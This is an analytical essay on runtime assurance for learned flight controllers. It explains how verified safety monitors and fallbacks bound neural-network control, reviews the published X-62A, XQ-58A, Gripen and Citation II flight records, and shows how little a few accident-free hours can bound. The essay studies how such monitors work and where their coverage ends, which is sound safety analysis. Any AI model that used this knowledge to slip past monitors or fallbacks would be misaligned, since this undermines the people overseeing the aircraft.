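# What aerospace flight-test records can show about runtime-assured learned autonomy

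## Runtime assurance and the claims drawn from flying it

Runtime assurance is a way of letting software that nobody has fully verified fly an aircraft. A simpler safety layer, which engineers have verified, monitors the aircraft and overrides or corrects the software's commands before the aircraft breaks a limit, such as a minimum altitude or a minimum distance from another aeroplane. The US Air Force has used the idea on human pilots since 2014, when it began fitting F-16s with a system that automatically pulls the aircraft out of a dive towards the ground. Interest has since spread to *learned controllers*, which are flight-control software, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. In 2023 learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who could disengage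 them. The Air Force cites those flights as proof that such software can fly safely. How much they prove depends on what the safety layer does and on which of several meanings "safely" has.

### Why a learned controller is hard to verify

Engineers develop a conventional autopilot by turning written requirements into control laws and then into code, whereas a learned controller is trained to score well under a scoring rule. In reinforcement learning, one common training method, a neural network receives the aircraft's state (such as position, speed and attitude) at fixed time steps, outputs a control action, and receives the next state and a reward. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop running for thousands to millions of simulated interactions, while the training algorithm adjusts the network's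 weights, the numbers that determine its output, to increase the reward. The network's response to a particular situation, such as a steep bank at 400 knots, therefore comes from its weights and not from a written requirement.

The usual way of checking airborne software does not work for learned components. Under DO-178C, the main software standard in civil aviation, a developer has to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else, a point Cofer (2020) stresses in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Engineers therefore trace each piece of code back to a requirement and record which parts their tests execute, since code that no test reaches may hold a function nobody asked for. Cofer, of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, points out that nothing in a learned component's source code traces back to design intent. Test coverage doesn't help either,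 because a neural network's code is mostly a short routine of multiplications and additions, and a single input can run nearly all of it. An engineer may therefore reach full coverage after one test and still know almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input. In 2020, Cofer did not consider mathematical proof of a network's properties ready to make up for these limits.

The remaining option is to fly the controller and count failures. Commercial aviation reserves the phrase "extremely improbable" for failures that occur about once in a billion flight hours, according to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). In their later hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues estimate that an autonomous controller might need hundreds of billions of hours of testing. A hundred aircraft flying day and night log 876,000 hours a year,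 so even one hundred billion hours would take them more than 100,000 years.

### How the safety layer works

With runtime assurance, engineers have to prove something simpler than the learned controller. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the design to the Simplex architecture of 1998. Lui Sha summed up its principle as using simplicity to control complexity, and illustrates it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They run the fast one inside a wrapper that stops it from adding, deleting or changing items, then check its output and set a timer. If the output is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list ends up sorted however bad the fast program is. This works because checking that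 a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

Steering commands for an aircraft can't be checked that cleanly, because nobody can tell in the middle of a manoeuvre whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes a weaker check, which is whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. His example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose normal control software is new and complex and whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay inside the region where the secondary one can keep it stable.

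In flight, the cycle starts when the *primary controller*, here the learned one, outputs a desired command. The *monitor* then checks whether the aircraft is approaching an unsafe state, because an aircraft can be inside its limits and already unable to avoid exceeding them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is braking deceleration. At that speed, with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 125 metres to stop. A monitor would have to act at least that far from the wall, and further still to allow for the distance the car covers while sensors and computers react.

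Engineers can compute the set of recoverable states in advance, though this becomes very hard for a full aircraft model. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the fallback manoeuvre during flight and intervene when the simulated path enters a buffer around the limit. The simulation is usually tractable, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

When the monitor detects a coming violation, a switch or filter blocks or alters the desired command, and the *fallback* takes over. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) went through this sequence in May 2016, after a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above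 the terrain. Engineers would count that as one *trip*, an event in which the safety layer takes control from the primary controller or alters its commands. The primary controller here was an unconscious pilot, but nothing in the safety layer depended on the controller being human, and that is the main reason the method appeals to people who want to fly neural networks.

The industry's common statement of the pattern is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. ASTM, a standards body, wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind and offers it as an alternative to assuring every component at design time. F3269 calls the untrusted part the "complex function" and surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks incoming data. Engineers must assure all of these surrounding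 parts to the level that a safety assessment dictates. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that if the learned controller's job is safety-critical, the parts that bound it have to meet the standard for safety-critical equipment.

Two ASTM definitions matter when reading a flight record. The first separates the threshold at which the monitor acts from the outer bounds within which the aircraft must stay. Crossing the threshold trips the monitor, which is normal operation and not a failure of runtime assurance, though it may well be evidence that the controller behaved poorly. The system fails only if the aircraft leaves the outer bounds. The second defines *coverage* as the overlap between the conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which some fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The designer must keep the aircraft from using the system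 outside that overlap.

Runtime assurance depends on the safety layer being easier to verify than the controller it guards, and Cofer lists this as an open problem. A layer that enforces an altitude floor is plainly easier to verify, but this is less obvious when the learned component handles perception. In his team's taxiing demonstration, a neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline using camera images. A monitor for that network needs its own way of finding the centreline, and the team ended up with three, based on satellite positioning, inertial sensors and conventional image processing. To provoke errors, they trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors detected the resulting drift and intervened. By then the safety layer was itself a fairly large piece of engineering, with another component to select whichever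 monitor was most reliable at the time.

### Switching, blending and the human fallback

In a switching design, the primary controller has full command until the monitor transfers it to the fallback. Some versions return control as soon as the aircraft is safe again, but this can make the system switch rapidly between the two controllers at the safety boundary, which wears out actuators and can upset the aircraft. Latched versions wait for a release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

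Blending designs intervene by degrees. One type continuously searches for the command closest to the desired one that still satisfies the safety constraints. Another mixes the desired command with the fallback's command, using a weight that runs from 0 (the primary controller has full control) to 1 (the fallback does). *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flying a filter of this second type on the X-62A with a human pilot as the primary controller. Interventions are harder to count in a blending design than in a switching design, which logs each switch as a separate event. A blend may alter commands slightly for minutes on end, and whether that counts as one intervention or forty depends on the threshold the analyst chooses.

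The fallback can also be a person. ASTM allows for this, and Nagarajan and colleagues report that flight tests of autonomous vehicles usually rely on a safety pilot as a "catch-all recovery function." Hobbs and colleagues planned several layers of protection for a hypothetical formation-flying test. A blending filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a set area. The test aircraft's automatic safety trips shut off the experiment if the aircraft leaves a restricted part of the flight envelope, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

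An automatic fallback covers only the hazards its designers listed, but it responds in milliseconds and does not tire. A safety pilot may notice hazards that nobody listed, but takes time to react and has a threshold for intervening that varies from day to day, and there is no specification against which to verify any of this. If the pilot is both the monitor and the fallback, the flight records partly reflect the pilot's performance, and an aircraft meant to fly with nobody on board will not have that pilot.

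### An equation for the accident rate

A rough sum keeps the different routes to an accident apart:

**accident rate ≈ d·p + u + s**

Here d is the rate of *demands*, situations in which the safety layer ought to act, whether or not it does. The *failure probability per demand*, p, is the chance that the monitor, switch and fallback together fail to keep the aircraft safe when a demand arises. The rate of accidents from hazards that no monitor covers is u, and the rate of accidents that the safety layer itself causes is s. All rates are per flight hour. The sum is approximate because it counts every failed demand as an accident, although some would cause no harm, and because adding the rates is accurate only if accidents are rare enough that overlap is negligible.

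As an invented example, suppose a demand arises once in 100 hours and the safety layer fails once in 1,000 demands. Then d·p is 0.01 × 0.001, or one accident in 100,000 hours. If uncovered hazards cause one accident in 20,000 hours, they account for five of every six accidents, and a perfect monitor would prevent only one in six. At the same demand rate, with u and s both zero, reaching one accident in a billion hours would require p to be one in ten million.

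The learned controller and the *operational profile* both affect d directly. The operational profile is the mix of situations the aircraft meets in use and how often each occurs. A clumsy controller in crowded airspace causes more demands than a smooth one in empty sky. This is presumably why ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function, and why the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues presents the method as adding to confidence in the primary controller, not replacing that confidence.

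Most of the mathematics concerns p. Hobbs and colleagues write that a safety layer proved correct keeps the system safe for all time "regardless of the chosen primary controller". In the equation, this means p = 0 for the covered hazards. If p really is zero, d doesn't matter, because the system stays safe however often the controller misbehaves. This is the best argument for relying on runtime assurance, and it is a strong one. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues say explicitly that the guarantee is void where the real aircraft departs significantly from the model. Engineers can extend the model to include bounded disturbances such as gusts, and the proof then depends on the bounds being correct.

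A proof about p does not constrain u. The filter in the planned formation test would guard against collisions and straying. Protection against any other hazard would depend on the automatic trips, the safety pilot, or luck.

As for s, the designers of Auto GCAS put it ahead of the system's main purpose, ranking their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere", "prevent collisions". The system must not pull up during aerial refuelling or landing. It must also not act on a failed navigation unit, which might lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. *False trips*, which occur when the aircraft was not heading for an unsafe state, are mostly just annoying, but one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Every hazard it used to cover would then move into u. An earlier threshold lowers p by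 giving the fallback more room, but it also causes more false trips, so designers have to balance the two.

### Four claims

People who cite flight tests of learned controllers may have any of four claims in mind, each of which generally takes more evidence than the one before:

1. Engineers can build such a system and fly it.
2. The safety layer works when a demand arises.
3. The whole system is safe enough for operational use.
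4. The same holds with a different or more capable controller.

One successful flight is enough to show that engineers can build and fly the system. This claim doesn't require an estimate of any term in the equation.

The claim that the safety layer works means that p is small. Evidence for this has to come from demands, whether they arise on their own or testers provoke them, so a thousand flight hours without a demand contribute nothing to it directly.

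A system is fit for operational use if its total accident rate, d·p + u + s, is below some acceptable rate under the operational profile the aircraft will meet. A system with a bad safety layer can pass this test if its controller is so good that demands hardly ever arise, because the accident rate can then be low even when p is high. An aircraft with a flawless safety layer can still be brought down by a hazard the layer doesn't cover.

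Much of the practical value lies in the claim about other controllers. ASTM lists the freedom to upgrade the complex function after certification, with minimal changes to the approval, among the benefits of the 2021 edition. Hobbs and colleagues go further and hold that engineers need not repeat the verification of the safety layer when the primary controller changes. That follows if p and u stay the same when the controller changes. But a new controller will certainly change d, and it may fly the aircraft into kinds of trouble that the old one never did, in which case p and u may change too.

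In April 2024 the Air Force announced that the X-62A's dogfights had served to "prove using non-deterministic artificial intelligence safely is possible within aerospace" (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). "Non-deterministic" seems to be used loosely here. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input unless its designers add randomness, so the word probably means behaviour that nobody can work out from a specification. Read literally, this is the first claim with "safely" added, that somebody has done it without an accident. The flights support that claim, and it was not trivial to show, given that, as Kohler notes, aviation had historically kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems because of high risk and the lack of independent control.

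The announcement contains neither an accident rate nor an operational profile, so it does not support the claim of fitness for operational use, though a reader could easily take "safely" as a statement about a rate. It also offers little evidence about p, since by Kohler's account the test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, comes closest to the claim about other controllers when he says that every lesson from the programme applies to every task one could give an autonomous system. But he is talking about lessons, and what the programme taught about testing learned controllers may well carry over to the next one even if the accident rate does not.

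## What has been flown, for how long, and with which fallback

Most public evidence about learned controllers flying full-size aircraft comes from the X-62A, a two-seat fighter that has imitated the handling of other aircraft, such as transports and business jets, for test pilots since the 1990s. At least six organisations have flown learned controllers on it since December 2022. The rest of the evidence comes from a few uncrewed jets, a Swedish fighter and a Dutch research aircraft, though it isn't clear whether the software on several of the uncrewed jets was learned.

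### How the X-62A's safety trips work

The X-62A had a safety layer long before it carried learned controllers, because it imitates other aircraft by letting experimental software fly it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, engineers proved its system of "safety trips" in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the computers in 2022. The system monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot.

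The ordinary F-16 flight control system stabilises the aircraft. Chris Cotting, director of research at the Test Pilot School, says in Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* that the experimental system is "completely independent" of those controls. If the aircraft violates a constraint, the experimental system disengages and the jet becomes a normal F-16 again. Experiments also have to stay within the restricted part of the flight envelope that Hobbs and colleagues describe, so the system should disengage while the ordinary controls can still recover the aircraft. The arrangement resembles Sha's Boeing 777 example, in which a trusted older controller backs up an untrusted new one. After the upgrade, the team flew the aircraft to check that all of this still worked before letting a learned controller fly it.

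The safety pilot sits in the back seat and can shut off the experimental software at any time, without waiting for an automatic trip. This pilot is an instructor with special training that only three people had in late 2022. A second person in the front seat loads controllers from a tablet. If a learned controller loses command, whether through an automatic trip or the safety pilot's decision, the safety pilot flies the aircraft.

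Bill Gray, a safety pilot for the dogfighting programme, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". He has evidently experienced some trips, though it is unclear from the remark whether a learned controller caused them. He also said that every flight test was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. In the same interview he called the learned controllers "completely unproven", so the rating must rest on the trips and the pilots, and a much worse controller would presumably have received the same rating.

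### From simulated opponents to live dogfights

Two programmes shared the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which tested controllers in dogfights. The Air Force Research Laboratory used it for Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), which tested controllers in combat beyond visual range. The jet flew real manoeuvres against only simulated opponents.

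The laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. Terry Wilson, who managed AACO, told Breaking Defense that there were about eight for ACE and roughly six for AACO, or 14 in all. He may have been rounding, or he may have counted twice any flight that served both programmes. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that an "artificial intelligence agent" flew for more than 17 hours, presumably in the same campaign. That averages about 85 minutes per flight over 12 flights. Many fighter sorties last only a little longer, and a human pilot first had to take the aircraft to the right altitude and speed. The 17 hours may therefore be total time in the air, in which case the time under learned control was shorter.

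The ACE controllers came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes controllers that taught themselves over "billions" of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots. The simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the developers had to add one before live flight. A controller that had learned to win by pulling more g than the structure allows would probably have caused many demands.

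In 2023 ACE moved on to live opponents. Kohler reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Col. James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, told Aerospace America that engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the jet was taxiing or already airborne. DARPA also swapped between developers' controllers throughout the flights. The 21 flights therefore tested many different controllers, and no single version can have flown many hours. The engineers' ability to work this way is evidence in the trips' favor. An AACO official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the trip system let his team fly updated controllers within hours "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues".

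It is unclear what the 21 flights include. Kohler's total seems to include the dogfights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 missions before the dogfights began. Adding the 12 flights of December 2022 could count some twice, since ACE flew some of those. AACO had flown ten X-62A sorties by August 2023, so the two programmes together probably made around 30 flights.

The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably the closing speed, in which case the distance between them shrank by 1,760 feet every second. A safety pilot who saw a pass go wrong at 2,000 feet would have had about a second to react, so the planned separation probably protected the crews better than anyone's reactions could.

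Kohler said that nobody used the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots never had to take control during the earlier flights either. Both statements describe what the pilots did, but a safety trip hands over the aircraft without any decision by the pilot. No public account of the programme gives the number of trips.

One of the networks flown on the X-62A was a liquid time-constant network, a recurrent neural network whose units respond faster or slower depending on their input. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its developers took it from training to live flight within six months. The programme had already fixed what the controller could observe, what it could command and how it would train. The paper also lists real sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries and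 missions other than air combat as things the X-62A still lacked after the dogfights. The crewed F-16s it flew against in 2023 were cooperative in the sense that they followed a test plan.

### Missile evasion, infrared sensing and new safety rules

Three later campaigns widened the range of tasks. On 23 February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced Have Remy, in which students at the Test Pilot School flew a missile-evasion controller through more than 100 test points. According to The Aviationist, a military aviation site, this was the first time a Lockheed controller had directly commanded the X-62A. Lockheed trained the controller on billions of simulated missions and sent updates to the jet within hours of a problem appearing. The company did not make clear how many flights the campaign took.

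The students also gave feedback on what Lockheed calls "novel AI monitoring algorithms", which compare a controller's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation. The trip system instead detects when the aircraft nears a limit. A controller can match its simulated behaviour and still fly towards the ground, or depart from that behaviour without any danger. Lockheed's account doesn't mention the algorithms taking control, so it doesn't document them as runtime assurance, though they might give a useful early warning.

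In April 2026, HAVE HEAT addressed the lack of sensors. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a live T-38 trainer, and the controller used the pod's data to fly the jet into an intercept position. At that rate, Have Remy's 100 test points would have taken about 30 flights, though evasion runs may well be quicker to set up. Public accounts of HAVE HEAT don't mention the T-38 trying to evade.

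A parallel campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to runtime assurance. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, writes that it included a third-party controller and tests of "enhanced safety rules to prevent autonomous vehicles from violating user-established operational limits". These rules could be an automatic filter between the controller and the aircraft, which would alter commands before the safety trips were needed. They could equally be restrictions inside the controller's own software, which wouldn't be runtime assurance because the untrusted part would be checking itself. Kohler doesn't specify which they were, whether the third-party controller was learned, or how often the rules took effect.

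### Uncrewed jets

Uncrewed jets are the obvious place to look for learned controllers with automatic fallbacks, because they have no cockpit for a safety pilot. The best candidate is the XQ-58A Valkyrie, which flew for three hours over the Eglin range in Florida on 25 July 2023 under controllers from the AACO team. Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023) makes clear that machine learning produced these controllers. They had already gone through millions of hours of simulation, the ten X-62A sorties, and ground tests with the XQ-58A's own hardware.

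Col. Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework", but the announcement doesn't list the layers. Because the aircraft was uncrewed, only onboard software or a person on the ground with a radio link could have taken over. Radio links can fail, so at least one layer was almost certainly automatic, though this is an inference from how uncrewed aircraft have to work. The announcement doesn't describe what the automatic layer could do or whether it acted during those three hours.

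Later uncrewed flights are harder to use as evidence. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight of more than four hours by General Atomics' YFQ-42A, a prototype for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are drones meant to fight alongside crewed jets. The aircraft carried Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace. Operators switched on the autonomy from a ground console, and a person sent mission-level commands during the flight. Mission autonomy software generally decides where the aircraft should go and what it should do there, and leaves the flying to a separate flight control system. Conventional planning software can make those decisions without machine learning. Taylor doesn't say whether Sidekick is learned and doesn't mention a monitor or fallback.

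Both prototypes have since flown with crewed aircraft. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported on Anduril's aircraft in mid-September, and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on its rival a week later. Flying near people makes a good safety layer more important, but it doesn't show that learned software was in command. The Aviationist lists F-22 pairing tests of the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, among the efforts leading up to the new drones, but those tests don't show it either. Until someone documents what software these three aircraft carried and what could override it, their flight hours shouldn't count as evidence about learned controllers under runtime assurance.

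### The Gripen and the question of who was flying

In 2025 Saab and Helsing, a German defence software company, tested a controller for air combat beyond visual range on a Gripen E, a fighter already in production. The controller, Centaur, manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports, citing Helsing's website, that Centaur was trained with reinforcement learning. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights between 28 May and 3 June, the third against a crewed Gripen D. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off the data that outside command normally supplies.

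Accounts differ on how much of the flying Centaur did. Saab (2025) announced that the Gripen "gave control to Centaur", and Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* mentions a safety pilot on board who could take over. But Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) reports that the first two flights took place through a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. If so, the pilot was the primary controller throughout and Centaur was an adviser. Saab is in the best position to know, and TWZ's more detailed account agrees with it, but Saab had a commercial interest in the more impressive version. Perhaps the first two flights used a real Gripen E against simulated opponents, and Shephard Media condensed the description.

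Antoine Bordes of Helsing said that by the third Gripen test flight, Centaur had flown the equivalent of around 50 pilot-years in a few hours. All of that flying was simulated, and Centaur's real experience amounted to three flights.

### A business jet that learned in the air

The fullest published results come from a Cessna Citation II that Delft University of Technology operates with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, report every trial from two campaigns with this aircraft, in November 2022 and August 2023. Most of the team worked at DLR, the German aerospace centre.

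Unlike the controllers on the X-62A, their controller learns during the flight and has no prior training. Each trial begins with 20 to 25 seconds in which the software moves the control surfaces in a set pattern and fits a linear model to the aircraft's response. A program then gives the controller pitch or roll rates to follow. The controller uses the model to estimate the long-run penalty for its tracking errors, and changes its commands to reduce that penalty. The estimate is a quadratic formula rather than a large neural network. After each trial, the team erased everything the controller had learned.

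Of 21 trials, 16 met the design specification. In two of the five failures, the fitted model had reversed signs, and in one of those the controller's commands were reversed too. In two others, the aircraft departed from level flight. The fifth had an oscillating response and a poor model. All five were among the first ten trials, in which the software learned in separate stages and then stopped. In the next 11 trials, the software kept learning throughout, and all of them met the specification. The change of method may explain the improvement, but the team was also adjusting its test signals and the length of the learning phase during the first ten trials, so a direct comparison would be biased against the older method. The specification also wasn't especially strict, since two of the trials that met it had oscillatory responses.

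The trials that Konatala and colleagues plot lasted about 80 to 100 seconds each, so all 21 trials probably total around half an hour of learned control. Readers can still learn more about how the controller fails from these trials than from the X-62A's 17 hours, because Konatala and colleagues published the failures and gave a reason for each.

It is less clear what protected the aircraft during a reversed command. A companion paper, *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024), describes an experimental fly-by-wire system that carries out the controller's commands, and a computer on which staff watched live data. The pilots were presumably the fallback, but the list of trials doesn't record who ended the failed ones, or how. The team also did not check four of its 15 design requirements: coping with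 turbulence and wind, quality of response, handling qualities, and engine failure. The lack of an engine-failure check is notable because the controller is meant to rescue aircraft after failures. The team changed the flaps and landing gear in flight as a milder substitute.

### Which primary, which fallback

The table shows who or what was flying in each programme and what the fallback was. Reports on the 2026 X-62A campaigns don't describe the trip system again, so the table's entries for those campaigns are based on the assumption that it stayed in place.

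| Programme | Amount flown | Primary controller | Safety layer | What takes over | Trip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, ACE and AACO, December 2022 | 12 flights, over 17 hours | Learned, air combat | Safety trips on over 200 limits | Normal F-16 controls, then safety pilot | Not published |
| X-62A, ACE, up to September 2023 | 21 flights, possibly without the dogfights | Learned, dogfighting | Safety trips | Normal F-16 controls, then safety pilot | Not published |
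| X-62A, Have Remy, announced February 2026 | Over 100 test points | Learned, missile evasion | Safety trips | Normal F-16 controls, then safety pilot | Not published |
| X-62A, HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | 8 flights, 27 intercepts | Probably learned, interception | Safety trips | Normal F-16 controls, then safety pilot | Not published |
| X-62A, HAVE HOLIDAYS, April 2026 | Not published | Third-party software, not established as learned | Safety trips and "enhanced safety rules" | Normal F-16 controls, then safety pilot; role of the rules unclear | Not published |
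| XQ-58A, July 2023 | 1 flight, 3 hours | Learned | "Multi-layer safety framework" | Not stated; nobody on board | Not published |
| MQ-20, tests with F-22 | Not established | Not established as learned | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| YFQ-42A with Sidekick, early 2026 | 1 flight, over 4 hours | Not established as learned | Not established | Not established | Not established |
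| YFQ-44A, 2026 | Has flown alongside F-35s | Not established as learned | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Gripen E, May to June 2025 | 3 flights | Learned, by most accounts | Not described | Safety pilot | Not published |
| Citation II, November 2022 and August 2023 | 21 trials | Learned during flight | Staff watching live data | Presumably the pilots | Trial outcomes published, trips not |

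The table omits systems in which a human is the primary controller and the fallback is automatic, although these are the best-documented kind of runtime assurance in flight. Auto GCAS works this way, as does the blending filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A in September 2024, through 14 test points, with a pilot who deliberately flew at the limits. In the flights where the primary controller was certainly learned and the fallback is known, the fallback was ultimately a person.

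The table supports the suspicion that few published flights pair a learned primary controller with an automatic fallback. No flight in it is documented as having a learned controller with a fallback that could have kept the aircraft safe without human help. The XQ-58A very likely had such a fallback, and HAVE HOLIDAYS may have had one, but in both cases the public description is only a phrase long.

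The X-62A's fallback is partly automatic. Its monitor and switch work automatically, and the F-16's own flight controls steady the aircraft before the pilot takes over. All of the X-62A's learned controllers have flown with this protection. But a steady aircraft can still be heading for the ground or another jet, and as far as public descriptions show, steering away from those was the safety pilot's job.

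A learned controller has been paired with a runtime safety filter in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, flying a model of the X-62A built from flight-test data. The simulation pointed the jet at another aircraft, and the automatic filter had to produce the evasive manoeuvre. The formation test that Hobbs and colleagues planned would have flown the same pairing, but there seems to be no published account of the flight, and Cofer's demonstration took place on the ground.

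This gap has a practical cause. When an aircraft has a cockpit, a test organisation has every reason to put a safety pilot in it, and the pilot becomes the fallback. Without a cockpit, the fallback has to be at least partly automatic, but the aircraft that have flown this way are military prototypes whose operators publish very little. The gap would matter less if one could combine the ACE flights, which show how the learned controllers behave, with the September 2024 flights, which show how an automatic fallback performs with a human at the stick. The shared airframe helps, but a test pilot pushing at a limit tests the fallback only in ways the pilot thinks of, and a neural network may approach the same limit at a different rate, or while exceeding two others.

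## What accident-free flight hours can bound

None of the public accounts of the X-62A's learned controllers mentions an accident. The standard way to estimate an upper limit on the accident rate from such a record is to treat the aircraft, its software, its safety layer and its pilots as a single unit, and calculate how high the unit's accident rate could be before an accident-free record would be surprising. This limits the sum d·p + u + s but doesn't show how much each term contributes.

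### The zero-failure bound

Suppose accidents occur at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, independently of one another. The chance of flying T hours without an accident is then e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the analyst finds the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

**e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T**

If the true rate were above 3/T, fewer than one in twenty campaigns of T hours would end without an accident. The true rate may be far lower, so 3/T is a limit, not an estimate. Having 95% confidence in this limit also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, warn that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings". Calculating the probability requires some belief about the rate before the test.

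The X-62A flew for 17 hours in December 2022. If learned controllers were in command throughout, the upper limit on their accident rate is 3/17, or about 0.18 per hour, which is one accident every five or six hours. For the XQ-58A's single three-hour flight, the limit is one accident per hour.

Analysts can also count flights. If each flight has the same chance q of an accident, the chance of 21 accident-free flights is (1 − q)²¹, which equals 0.05 when q is about 13%. Counting all of the roughly 30 flights by the two X-62A programmes lowers this limit to just under 10%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest counting by flight for flight-control systems because dangerous failures are most likely during take-off and landing. That reason is weaker for the X-62A because a human pilot took off before handing over control.

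### Hours needed for common targets

Turned around, the formula gives the accident-free hours needed to rule out a given rate, T = 3/λ.

| Accident rate to rule out, per hour | Accident-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

For a fighter, the natural comparison is the rate of Class A mishaps, the US military's most serious category, which covers any accident that kills or permanently and totally disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. Over the F-16's service life, the rate has been in the low single digits per 100,000 flight hours. If the rate is taken as three, a learned controller would need to fly 100,000 hours without a Class A mishap to show that it was no worse. At the December 2022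 campaign's pace of about an hour a day, that would take more than 250 years.

The limit from 17 hours is about 6,000 times the F-16's accident rate. An aircraft a hundred times as accident-prone as an ordinary F-16 would still have had a 95% chance of flying those hours without an accident. The accident-free record therefore barely helps distinguish a controller as safe as an F-16 pilot from one a hundred times worse.

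The F-16's rate is an imperfect benchmark because it includes engine failures and bird strikes that would have happened whoever was flying. It also varies from year to year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that the Air Force's overall flight mishap rate reached a ten-year high in 2024, and that in 2025 the service had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade.

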